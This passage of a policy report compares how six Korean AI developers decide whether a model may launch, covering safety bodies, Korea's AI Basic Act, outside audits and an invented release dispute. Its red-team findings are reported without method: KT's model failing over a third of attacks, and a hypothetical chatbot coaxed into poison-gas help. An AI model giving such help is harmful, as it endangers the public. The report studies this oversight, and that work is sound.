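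In a second reorganisation in December, KT cut its executives by a further 25% to speed up decisions (박, 2026, *박윤영 KT, 경영 효율화·세대교체로 ‘확실한 성장’ 승부*). It also put a sales executive in charge of the AI business division, with the stated aim of producing real results from AI. *KT 'AX' 사업조직 전면 개편..."필사즉생 필생즉사"* (박, 2026) lists three laboratories in the research institute, for frontier AI, AI agents and data. The Center isn't among them, but it could be a smaller unit that the article left out, or KT could have moved it elsewhere.

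The latest clear evidence of the Center's activity is a revised version of its technical report, dated 19 March 2026. The latest report that names Bae as the officer is from January. Neither the Center nor the post should be treated as current until KT confirms that it still exists. The same applies to the Deployment Safety Board, because many of the executives who could have sat on it have left or changed jobs.

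### The portal and the officer compared

The two systems differ most in where a review begins and who has the expertise to challenge a team. The answers for KT in this table describe its system before March 2026.

| Question | SK Telecom | KT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers a review? | A developer registers a new AI project | Deployment of an AI system |
| 2. Who assesses the risk? | The business team, then the governance team and red team | The product team's representative, using methods from the Center, with an independent red team |
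| 3. Who decides? | Not published | Probably the Deployment Safety Board |
| 4. Does the launch wait for approval? | Not published | Probably |
| 5. Is there a stop rule? | None published | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| 6. Who can overrule the body, and does that leave a record? | Not published | Not published, though KT documents the steps before the review |
| 7. Whom do its members report to? | The chief privacy officer, since December 2025 | The Center was part of the technology group |

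SK Telecom's portal is better at detecting projects. Review starts when the project does, everyone answers the same questions, and a small governance team can track many services. The portal is weaker when the business team misunderstands its own product, because the team's answers affect the rating, the checklist and the red team's starting point.

KT's Center was better equipped to notice what a development team had missed. Its staff had their own tests and published unflattering results, and they could cite the company's written rule to demand a delay. If KT had been building the call assistant, the Center could have told the Deployment Safety Board that the summaries leaked private details and that company policy required the release to wait. SK Telecom's red team could also have demanded a fix, but it had no published rule to cite if the developers wanted to launch first.

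But SK Telecom's portal has held up better than KT's system through changes of leadership. SK Telecom changed its chief executive, moved AI governance to another officer, and was upgrading the portal within about three months. KT's system depended more on one executive and her unit, and public references to both stop around the time the new chief executive arrived. Managers can ignore a portal's findings while it keeps running, so its survival is little proof that it affects decisions. But a developer at SK Telecom still has a place to register a project, while an engineer at KT who wanted to invoke the 2024 rule would first have to find out who now has the authority to apply it.

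## What Korea's AI Basic Act requires inside a company

Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't require companies to give any safety body power over releases. Providers of high-impact AI must plan for risks, have people supervise the system and keep records. Developers of the largest models must report to the government on how they manage risk. So far, neither set of duties applies widely. In January 2026 the government did not yet consider any domestic service high-impact, and LG's first K-EXAONE model took about 1.5% of the computing that would bring it under the rules for the largest models.

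### The Act, the decree and the guidelines

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. It states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to an enforcement decree. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT has also published five compliance guidelines. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry released drafts in September 2025 and took comments for about four months before finalising them.

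The duties fall on "AI business operators". These are developers, who build and provide AI, and deployers, who offer products or services that use a developer's AI. The law firm Shin & Kim names Naver as a typical developer in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), and a company can be both at once. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) matches the main duties to their articles:

| Duty | Who has it | What the company must do | Article of the Act |
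|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Providers of high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label what generative AI produces | 31 |
| **Safety of the largest models** | Developers above the compute threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a risk management system and report the results to the science minister | 32 |
| **Classification** | All AI business operators | Check beforehand whether a product or service is high-impact | 33 |
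| **Safety and reliability** | Providers of high-impact AI | Plan for risks, protect users, supervise the system and keep records | 34 |
| **Impact assessment** | Providers of high-impact AI | Make efforts to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand | 35 |

Articles 23 to 25, 27 and 28 of the decree fill in the detail.

### What a provider of high-impact AI has to do

Whether an AI system can be high-impact depends first on the area in which it is used. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including health care, medical devices, energy, drinking water, nuclear safety, transport, hiring and lending, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The decree can add others.

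Suppose a company plans to sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. In testing, the tool gives lower scores to people who have taken long breaks from work, many of them mothers. The sales team wants to launch next week.

The company first has to decide whether the tool is high-impact. It can do this itself or ask the science minister to confirm it, sending documents such as an overview of the service. A reviewer who disagrees with the sales team could suggest asking the minister, who has no stake in the launch. But only the company can make the request, so an executive who preferred not to know could refuse to send it.

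If the tool is high-impact, Article 34 requires these measures:

- **A risk management plan**, which the company has to put into practice as well as write.
- **A plan for explaining the AI.** As far as is technically possible, it covers the final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data.
- **Measures to protect users.**
- **Human management and supervision** of the system.
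- **Documents** showing that the company took these measures, which it must keep for five years.

The company must also post the main points on its website or at its premises, along with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI. It may leave out trade secrets. None of the frameworks that Naver, Samsung or LG have published names a person responsible for supervising a particular product, so posting these names gives outsiders useful new information.

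These measures would help the job applicants in some ways. A competent risk plan should cover career breaks, and an explanation of the criteria might expose the fault even if the testers had missed it. But the duties don't settle whether the tool can launch next week. No rule in Shin & Kim's account sets a level of risk at which the company must hold the tool back, or requires the named supervisor to work outside the sales team. Supervision could mean that someone checks rankings and can switch the tool off once employers are using it. That is valuable, but it doesn't include the power to refuse the launch.

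The decree may have gone slightly further at an earlier stage. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that providers of high-impact AI would have to set up risk management organisations. Shin & Kim's account of the final rules refers to risk management plans instead. The difference is fairly minor, because a two-person team under the head of sales would count as an organisation.

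The appendices to the ministry's guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, contain a form of about 17 pages for recording safety measures, a self-check list and a form completed for a hiring system. Completing the safety-measures form honestly would make a team think about people it had overlooked and leave a record that investigators could read years later. But the company does the checking itself, and the record would include a reviewer's objection only if somebody wrote it down.

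The duties could grow without a new law. Article 34 ends with a general item, which Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* translates as other necessary matters "deliberated and resolved by the committee". The committee is apparently the national AI committee, which the president chairs. It might use the item to require an independent sign-off before launch, although companies would probably object that such a large change needs a vote in the Assembly.

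The duty to assess a product's effect on basic rights is weaker than the others. Under Article 35, which the ministry reproduces in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), a provider "must make efforts" to carry out the assessment before it offers the product. A company that tried but did not finish in time might well have complied. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to assessed products. Naver's ASF 2.0 is stricter, since it makes the assessment a fixed step before a high-risk service launches.

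### Whether any Korean service is high-impact yet

The government interpreted "high-impact AI" narrowly when the Act took effect. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described it as fully automated systems in critical sectors whose decisions could seriously affect people. According to the article, the government said that no domestic service met this description, though self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above could later. At level 4, a car drives itself within set conditions and doesn't need a person ready to take over.

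The definition of high-impact AI in CSET's translation doesn't include full automation. Shin & Kim give recruitment and loan screening as examples of high-impact services, and the ministry chose hiring for its completed form. These facts are compatible if hiring systems can be high-impact in principle but every one on the Korean market leaves the final decision to a person.

However, the narrow reading gives companies an easy way to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI. If the seller of the ranking tool adds a recruiter who approves each list, the tool may no longer be high-impact. That is a good result if the recruiter reads the applications, but if the recruiter approves 300 lists in an afternoon, the applicants are no better off and the seller no longer needs a risk management plan.

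Under the narrow reading, Article 34 doesn't cover most of what the six developers release. A search assistant, a messenger chatbot or a phone feature isn't obviously in a listed area, and a general-purpose model belongs to no area until someone builds a service with it. When LG or SK Telecom publishes a model's weights and another firm builds a hiring tool from them, the duties more naturally fall on the firm with the tool. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act offers "scant detail" on which companies in the supply chain each duty covers, and that the decree and guidelines had to address this.

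### The compute threshold in numbers

Article 32 covers what Shin & Kim call large-scale AI. Its duties look more like the Frontier AI Safety Commitments than anything else in the Act, because the developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. A model falls under the article if it meets three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ operations in total (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
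- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It is likely to have a wide and serious effect on basic rights.

International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the same figure and the same three tests.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate includes only that fraction.

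LG reported using about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train the first K-EXAONE model, roughly 1.5% of the threshold.

For other models, the same formula gives the amount of training text needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The full name of K-EXAONE 2.0 indicates 750 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so each token takes 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, operations. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold after about 450 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. With that much text, K-EXAONE 2.0 would have reached about 3% of the threshold.

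| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| **Mi:dm 2.0 Base (KT)** | At most 11.5 billion | At least 1,450 trillion |
| **K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG)** | 37 billion | 450 trillion |
| **A.X K2 (SK Telecom), if it activates the same share as K-EXAONE 2.0** | 34 billion | 490 trillion |
| **A.X K2, if every parameter were active** | 688 billion | 24 trillion |
| **Naver's planned model, if every parameter were active** | 500 billion | 33 trillion |

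The last two rows are extreme cases. Using all the parameters of a model this size is so expensive that developers usually design it to activate only a small share of them. But the rows show that a Korean company could cross the threshold with a model of a size it already builds, if it designed the model to use all its parameters and had the processors.

The decree counts cumulative compute, including later training. LG made K-EXAONE 2.5 by training version 2.0 further, so the compute used for both probably counts. Even if the extra eight weeks of training had doubled the total, which is unlikely, the model would still be far below the threshold.

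So Article 32 probably covers no model that any of the six has released. This is consistent with Asia News Network's report that only a very limited set of advanced models would qualify. One practical advantage of a compute threshold over a test of dangerous abilities is that a developer can calculate before training starts whether the duties will apply. But like the compute trigger in Naver's 2024 framework, the threshold misses dangers that come from better data or access to tools.

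A developer that crossed the threshold would have to send its results to the minister, who would then know about a serious risk that the public might never hear of. But Shin & Kim mention no need to wait for the minister's approval before release, and Article 32 has no equivalent of the stop rule in the Seoul commitments. The ministry's safety guideline also covers continuous monitoring and how to determine who is responsible for the duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*.

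### Ethics committees and company directors

Article 28 of the Act covers AI ethics committees, but they are voluntary. Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates its title as "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees". CSET describes the law as encouraging such committees, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes it as giving them a legal basis. The committees are meant to help organisations follow the national ethics principles that Article 27 provides for. The government issued those principles on 21 August 2026, in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI. The preface raises concerns such as overdependence on AI, lost jobs and disinformation. A committee could cite these concerns when debating a product, but they are too general to settle whether to launch it.

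A legal basis may give a committee some standing inside the company and makes the committee harder to abolish quietly, but it doesn't make the committee's view binding on a product team. LG and Kakao had ethics committees before the Act took effect, so the article recognises an existing practice more than it creates a new one.

Articles 31 to 35 don't require a company to form a board committee for AI, appoint a safety officer who is independent of the business, or obtain anyone's approval before it releases a model or service. The closest requirement is to name a supervisor for high-impact AI, who can be an ordinary manager. The law firm Shin & Kim sensibly advises companies to clarify which internal organisation is responsible for AI and to write its role into company rules, but this advice isn't in the Act.

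Directors still have duties under general company law. Korea's Commercial Act makes the board responsible for supervising how directors carry out their work, and each director owes the company a duty of care. Both duties apply to AI even though neither mentions it. If the directors of the company with the ranking tool learned that the tool marked down mothers, they could order management to hold it back, even without an AI committee.

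This general duty is a weak substitute for a release gate. It depends on the directors hearing about the problem, and at Naver, for example, a working group of staff chooses which AI concerns to raise with them. It also requires only reasonable care, so directors who considered the fault and approved the launch for plausible business reasons might have done nothing unlawful. The duty probably has its main effect before launch, because an executive who has received a written warning knows that shareholders may later ask what the board did about it. This gives safety staff a good reason to put their objections in writing.

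### Fines and the grace period

The penalties are small. The largest fine Shin & Kim list is 30 million won (about $20,000), for offences such as failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI. A foreign company may need a Korean representative once its AI services bring in 10 billion won a year, and the largest fine would be 0.3% of that revenue.

If a company neglects its duties on high-impact AI, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem rather than fining it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists breaking such an order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. The Chambers article also refers to suspension orders, so the ministry may have some power to halt unlawful conduct. This is the closest the Act comes to a power to stop a product, but it belongs to the government and depends on a breach of the Act. If the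 seller of the ranking tool had completed all its plans and records, launching the tool with a known bias would not obviously breach the Act, though laws against discrimination in hiring would still apply.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, so it will last until at least 22 January 2027. During that time, the ministry will investigate or impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. None of the six companies is known to have received a fine or a corrective order under the Act.

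The duties themselves have applied since January 2026. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend them and promised flexible enforcement instead. When a compliance officer tells a sales team that the law requires a risk plan, the team can therefore reply, also correctly, that nobody is likely to check until something goes badly wrong.

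Changes to the Act so far have mostly concerned support for industry. The Assembly amended it on 20 January 2026, two days before it took effect, and the amended version includes articles on the cost of using AI products and on research institutes. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes a revised decree, approved on 14 July, that covers public procurement, help for people who have difficulty using AI, and support for start-ups. Neither source lists a new duty concerning who makes release decisions.

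A wider revision of the Act may follow. The ministry planned a task force on improving it from February 2026, and MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry brought industry, academia and civil society into a formal review. In late August, the ministry was still consulting on a draft notice about how developers should carry out their safety duties under Article 32.

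### Industry's case and its critics

Trade bodies have mostly asked for the duties to be clearer or to start later. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, complained that the Act and the draft decree applied the term "AI business operator" too broadly. It wanted separate duties for developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into a service. This is a fair point even for someone who wants strict rules, because if LG and the seller of a hiring tool each assume that the other has tested for bias, nobody is responsible for delaying the launch.

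The software industry group BSA (2026) asked the ministry on 24 August to postpone the draft notice on Article 32 until the revision of the Act was finished. Otherwise, companies would risk building a system for rules that soon changed. Postponing the notice would leave the largest models without detailed safety rules for longer, and revisions of this kind often take longer than planned.

김 and 오마르 of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, raise a more basic objection in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). They argue that compute thresholds and high-impact labels lead to reporting duties that add administrative work without making companies more accountable. They are largely right about release decisions, because a company can complete every form required by Article 34 without changing who approves a launch. But they may undervalue the records, which would matter in an investigation after an accident.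 The English version, *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), proposes letting the ministries that know each sector design and enforce the rules. A health regulator would probably judge a medical AI assistant better than a general AI office would, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so the proposal would do little to improve decisions about releasing one.

Other critics think the duties are too weak. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, November 2025) reported objections that the decree covered too little and neglected risks to human rights. One side in that debate called the result "effectively unregulated". IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the government had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and minimising its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace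 period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

Later events mostly support the critics' description. The government went ahead with the grace period and said that no domestic service was high-impact. A defender could answer that a new law needs time and that companies are more honest with a regulator that isn't about to fine them. That defence will be more convincing if the ministry starts enforcing the duties in 2027 instead of extending the grace period. Wider coverage and larger fines would make it more expensive for an executive to ignore a safety committee's advice. That might be nearly as useful as giving the committee a vote on launches, which these changes would not do.

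### What the companies changed

The Act has influenced how companies sort and check their AI. Naver cites it as a reason for ASF 2.0, and LG AI Research cites it as one reason for making its project assessments risk-based. SK Telecom upgraded the procedure for its review portal on the day the Act took effect.

Most of the review bodies are older than the Act. Kakao set up its group ethics committee in 2022, the year LG began piloting its assessments. Kakao's AI Safety group and KT's Responsible AI Center both date from April 2024, eight months before the Assembly passed the Act. Companies may have anticipated the law, but the Seoul summit, foreign rules and customers' worries were also pushing them toward internal review.

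None of the changes that cite the Act is known to have given a safety body the power to refuse a release. The Act also did not stop Naver from leaving the old "do not deploy" rule out of ASF 2.0.

Lawyers and compliance staff are the most likely to have gained influence. Someone has to decide whether a product is high-impact, and a service team that would argue with an ethics officer about fairness may hesitate to contradict the legal department about the law. This could slow a risky launch in a listed area such as hiring. It would have much less effect on the release of a general-purpose model below the compute threshold, because the legal department could honestly advise that Articles 32 and 34 don't apply.

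## Checking company accounts against outside evidence

Most public information about these companies' safety bodies comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have graded Naver's framework, certified systems or products at SK Telecom, KT and LG, and heard all six companies report on their promises. None of these checks has produced a public finding on whether a safety body can stop a release, mainly because the outsiders were examining something else.

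### How outsiders grade Naver's framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies and records which of nine elements each contains. METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Naver's policy contains five: safeguards for deployment, conditions for halting a deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updates. It lacks capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

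Naver's credit for halting deployment in METR's December 2025 comparison is out of date, because Naver removed the old instruction not to deploy when it published ASF 2.0 seven months later. The credit for accountability is weak evidence of actual oversight, because all twelve companies received it and METR counts intentions to set up oversight.

Samsung is not among the twelve. A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, mentions Samsung's on-device framework under "Other companies", beside IBM's summary of its existing practices. That placement seems fair, since Samsung's framework sets no thresholds for severe risks.

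SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they looked for relevant passages, gave a score from 0 to 100% and explained it. Colleagues then reviewed the scores. Naver scored 10% overall, the second-lowest result. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Naver did better on governance, scoring 18% against a median of 20%.

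| Part of the governance score | Weight | Naver's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 13% | 3 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 12% | 2 |
| Audit | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 45% | 9 |
| Risk culture | 10% | 8% | 1 |
| Transparency | 5% | 32% | 2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **18** |

Half of Naver's governance score comes from one line in ASF Beta that gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. SaferAI gave Naver 90% for this, the same as OpenAI, although a working group controls which cases Naver's directors see. The researchers acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not its quality.

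The criterion closest to release authority is the protocol for go/no-go decisions. Naver received 50% for the ASF Beta matrix, though the researchers noted that the matrix did not show who makes the decisions. This criterion makes up a sixteenth of the governance score. If Naver's mark fell to zero because ASF 2.0 has no stop rule, its governance score would drop from 18% to about 15%. A generous mark of 75% for Naver's CRO, under the criterion for having an executive risk officer, would offset most of that drop. A company could therefore abandon its stop rule and keep nearly the same governance grade.

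Naver's overall score might fall further, because the study scores commitments to pause separately. Naver also earned 90% for its review timetable, but ASF 2.0 drops that timetable.

SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The study prints its quotations and reasoning, so readers can check the marks, but they can't check whether companies follow their frameworks. SaferAI points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, although xAI's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

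### What an ISO auditor examines at SK Telecom

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI. An auditor typically reads the company's documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. SK Telecom, which is certified under the standard, says its assessment covered AI policy, risk handling, impact assessment, ethics and regulatory compliance, and transparency in management.

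The standard also has controls that bear on release decisions, including a written deployment plan, with the company's requirements met before deployment, and a process for reporting concerns. But the company chooses most of the requirements. If SK Telecom required only a self-assessment by the business team before launch, an auditor could confirm that the team had completed one, and the system might well conform. The certificate alone wouldn't show whether the company required that or the red team's signature.

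SK Telecom appears to have received its certificate in 2024. Its announcement describes events from January and March of that year, including the publication of the T.H.E. AI principles, and quotes Jung Jai-hun as Chief Governance Officer. So the first audit came before the company opened its review portal in September 2025 and put its privacy officer in charge of AI governance that December. Certified companies normally have yearly follow-up audits, so an auditor may have examined the new arrangements since.

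A certificate also covers only the part of a company within its stated scope. A certificate for Samsung's appliance business, for example, would not show how its phone business decides whether an AI feature is ready.

### KT's certificate and top grade

KT's certificate covers a model, Mi:dm K 2.0 Base. Digital Today reported KT's announcement that it was the first AI model in Korea to obtain version 2.0 of the AI reliability certification from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body. In 2024 the TTA analysed a large set of attempted attacks on AI systems from a public red-team challenge and identified seven main risks, including misinformation, illegal content and cyberattacks.

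The announcement doesn't include the certification criteria or the results, so it's unclear how much of this experience the TTA applied to KT's model. In KT's own tests, more than a third of attacks succeeded against Mi:dm 2.0 Base, apparently the same model. KT may still deserve the certificate, since an examiner could reasonably certify good development practices or count on a filter to stop many attacks. But the certificate doesn't rule out faults that a safety officer would want fixed before launch. KT has since moved on to Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro.

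Even a thorough examination of a model would not show who at KT could have blocked its release. The certificate would be better evidence of release authority if KT had a rule against releasing uncertified models and had postponed one that failed.

In 2025, KT also received "Advanced", the highest of four grades on a responsible AI roadmap from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. GSMA's *Executive Sponsorship* describes the roadmap, launched in 2024, as guidance for operators on assessing and improving their own maturity. One of the roadmap's measures is whether senior leaders actively shape responsible AI and provide resources for it.

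This is weak evidence because the roadmap is a self-assessment tool. A company can give itself credit for having a powerful safety officer without showing that the officer has ever won a dispute. Digital Today reports that GSMA does the evaluating, so GSMA may have reviewed KT's answers. But neither account describes anyone inspecting launch records or interviewing a team whose launch was delayed.

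KT says its "Advanced" grade means that responsible AI is embedded in the company's culture. But KT received the grade before it changed chief executives, so the grade is poor evidence of who can delay a release now.

### LG's assessor and LG's product

The engineering body IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a programme that assesses AI products on accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. An assessor sets the scope and reviews documents, and then the IEEE Standards Association validates the result. LG Electronics' home hub, ThinQ On, was the first AI product to receive the certificate. The assessor was LG AI Research, which in 2024 had become the first organisation in Korea to qualify for that role.

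LG AI Research assessed the hub for LG Electronics, a separate company that also belongs to LG Group. The group's leaders would presumably prefer a certificate to a public failure, and the two companies' ethics officers need to keep working together. Reporting a serious privacy fault in the hub would cause trouble for a sister company, so an outside firm could do it more easily.

The main protection against this conflict is the IEEE Standards Association's review, which the association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* describes as independent and multi-stage. The review offers less protection if the reviewers relied on LG AI Research's file instead of examining the hub themselves, because they could catch weak reasoning in the file but might miss a fault that the assessor had left out.

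The association is also LG's partner and promotes certification and training in the same article. It writes that LG closed about 82% of the risks it identified, but LG claimed only to have carried out about 82% of its planned measures. The error is small, but it shows how a friendly outsider can overstate a company's claim when repeating it.

CertifAIEd could support a release gate if LG Electronics refused to sell an AI product until it had the certificate. LG AI Research could then delay an affiliate's launch. LG has announced no such rule, and the hub's certificate does not show who approves EXAONE models.

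### The six companies' progress reports

On 26 November 2024, six months after the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the science ministry held a conference on trustworthy and safe AI at the War Memorial of Korea in Seoul. All six developers described their progress on risk management, research and internal governance to more than 200 people, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*.

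Some companies presented new work, such as Naver's ASF Beta and Kakao's AI Safety Initiative, and reporting in public gave each company a reason to have something ready. But the companies assessed themselves, and Asia Economy mentions no check by the ministry or findings on individual companies. The day also included an awards ceremony for trustworthy AI, so companies were unlikely to face hard questions about launches that went ahead despite objections.

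The Pledge has no rule requiring a company to hold back a model, so a company could report fully on it without discussing any model it had held back. Naver and Samsung made a stricter promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and could have been asked about that, but the article mentions only the Pledge.

The six companies are not known to have reported together again, and later follow-up came from individual companies. Samsung announced its safety framework in Paris in February 2025, and Naver presented ASF 2.0 at the Seoul Forum on AI Safety in July 2026, as Lee reported. Both events gave outsiders a new document to read, but neither was a review of what the company had done under its earlier promises.

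### What the Korean AI Safety Institute can do

The government opened its AI Safety Research Institute under the science ministry in November 2024. In January 2025 its director, Kim Myung-ju, said its first project was a system for finding, analysing and reducing hidden risks in AI. He said in Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* that the institute would start that year with companies including LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao. It also planned to evaluate the safety of AI services. Kim's examples of risks included an AI service that helps someone with no hacking skills write malware, and a chatbot whose cultural bias changes with the language of the question.

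Kim described this as cooperation and did not claim that the institute can demand a model for testing. The institute therefore probably needs a developer's agreement to test a model, at least one that isn't yet public. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, the institute's legal basis, gives it tasks such as analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and working on standards. It does not give the institute the task of approving releases, so a bad test result would not by itself delay a launch.

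An outside test could help someone inside the company oppose a release. Suppose Naver's AI Safety Center objects to a chatbot that writes working malware. The head of the service might dismiss the Center's own test as unrealistic, but would find it harder to dismiss the same result from a government institute. An executive who launched anyway would also find the decision hard to explain after an attack.

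However, Kim said that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential. A company is more likely to hand over an unfinished model if its faults won't appear in the press, but confidentiality also prevents the public from finding out whether a company launched a model after a bad result. The institute could protect sensitive details and still publish whether it tested each model before release, whether it found a serious fault, and whether the developer fixed that fault before launch.

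Kim described his role as a "Sherpa" who would help companies meet the safety requirements for selling AI abroad. He has also joined Kakao's outside panel on AI ethics. Both roles could improve companies' practices, but they make him more of an adviser than an inspector.

### Records that would settle the question

Board agendas are the easiest records to obtain, since some companies already publish them. A useful entry would record a vote on a named model or service before its launch. The relevant agendas at Samsung are those of the Sustainability Committee for 2026. However, an item called "AI risk management" could be anything from a disputed launch to a training update.

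A log of refusals would show more about ordinary launches. It would record each of the safety body's decisions, any conditions it set, and the planned and actual launch dates. The number of refusals alone could mislead, because a body that refused nothing in a year might approve everything, or teams might have fixed every serious fault because they expected a refusal. Delays and conditions would help distinguish between these explanations. SK Telecom's portal and Kakao's signed checklists probably already hold some of this information, and either company could publish yearly totals without naming unreleased products.

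Records of overruled objections would be the best evidence, but companies have the most reason to keep them private. One complete record would show whether the launch waited while executives considered the objection. It would also help outsiders judge the decision later, because they could check whether the predicted harm happened. A record of an objection that executives accepted would be nearly as useful if the business unit had wanted to go ahead with the launch.

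Outsiders could learn from these files without companies publishing them. An auditor could read them in confidence, compare the dates of each objection, approval and release, and publish only how many launches were held back. The auditor should choose which launches to examine, because a company would be tempted to offer the ones that went smoothly.

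## One risky release taken through six companies

This section applies each company's published rules to an invented dispute, because no Korean developer has published the record of a real one. In the invented dispute, testers find a severe danger a week before launch. Only Kakao has stated that a launch waits for a named approver, and only KT has published a current rule that would postpone this launch. At all six companies, the safety staff could advise against the launch but have no published power to stop it.

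### The finding

A company plans to launch a general-purpose chatbot, built on its own new model, on a Monday. A week earlier, a tester gets the chatbot to give detailed help with making a poisonous gas, including steps that public sources leave out. The trick works about once in 20 attempts. The head of the service team wants to launch on time and add a filter two weeks later, while the safety staff want the filter in place before launch.

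Outside rules probably wouldn't settle the dispute, so the outcome depends on the company's own procedure. The model is well short of the frontier, so the stop rule that Naver and Samsung accepted in Seoul doesn't cover it. It is also far below the AI Basic Act's compute threshold, and a general chatbot isn't obviously high-impact AI under the Act.

Each answer below has one of three marks:

- **Stated:** the company, or a report of what it said, answers the question for a launch like this one.
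- **Implied:** the answer follows from other things the company has published.
- **Not stated:** public documents leave the question open, though an internal rule may answer it.

### Naver under ASF 2.0 and ASF Beta

At Naver, the finding would go to the AI Safety Center, which works with service teams throughout development (implied). NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) makes the board the final authority on AI safety but doesn't name anyone to approve a launch. The board would therefore decide only if the risk management working group raised the case (implied). The framework doesn't state whether the launch would wait in the meantime. The CRO, who oversees the Center, could presumably overrule it, as could the board (implied).

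Under ASF 2.0, the chatbot is a general-domain service with a broad scope, so Naver must set suitable safety measures in advance. The Center could cite this requirement against the service team. The matrix relies on "post-launch response and improvement" only for low-risk services with a narrow scope. The head of the service could reply that refusal training is the measure Naver set in advance, and that the model already refuses 19 times out of 20. ASF 2.0 doesn't specify how well a measure has to work, so both sides could claim to be following it.

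The Center would have a much stronger case under ASF Beta. Naver could not release a general-purpose system with a high need for safeguards until it had added them. It also wrote that it should deploy systems only if their safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". A filter that doesn't exist yet can't meet that condition, so the launch would have to wait (stated).

ASF Beta has probably lapsed, but if it still applied, its vague categories would matter less here than they did for the health-information service. A service team could dispute whether missing drug warnings created a high need for safeguards, but it could hardly dispute this for poisonous gas, because Naver's own example of dangerous misuse is biochemical weapons.

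### Samsung and LG AI Research

Suppose Samsung's version of the chatbot runs on a phone, so that the company's on-device safety framework applies. Samsung's *AI Ethics* lists "dangerous information" among the risks that its safety tests cover, so Samsung means to catch this danger. Samsung states that the development team would receive the finding and choose the repair. The evaluation team would then check that the developers had fixed the fault "promptly and effectively". A filter added two weeks after launch might count as prompt. Samsung does not state whether the launch would wait.

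The AI Governance Council reports important issues to the chief executive's AI Strategy Committee, and a model's ability to help with a chemical weapon would surely count as important. This implies that the chief executive would probably decide and could overrule the evaluators. Samsung's sustainability report instead says that important issues go to a committee of independent directors. If that account is right, directors without sales targets might hear about the danger, but perhaps not within a week.

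At LG AI Research, the AI Ethics Office or the AI Safety Task Force would receive the finding (implied). The project's impact assessment would assign the repair a person in charge, a deadline and a priority, presumably P0, the highest. The deadline could still fall after the launch. The executives on the AI Ethics Committee would decide and could overrule the safety staff (implied). Whether the launch would wait is not stated.

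The service team's plan to add a filter two weeks after release would be much worse if LG published the model's weights, as it did with K-EXAONE, because the filter would protect only LG's own chatbot. LG would have to retrain the model before release instead. LG's published assessment procedure has no separate rule for releases it can't take back.

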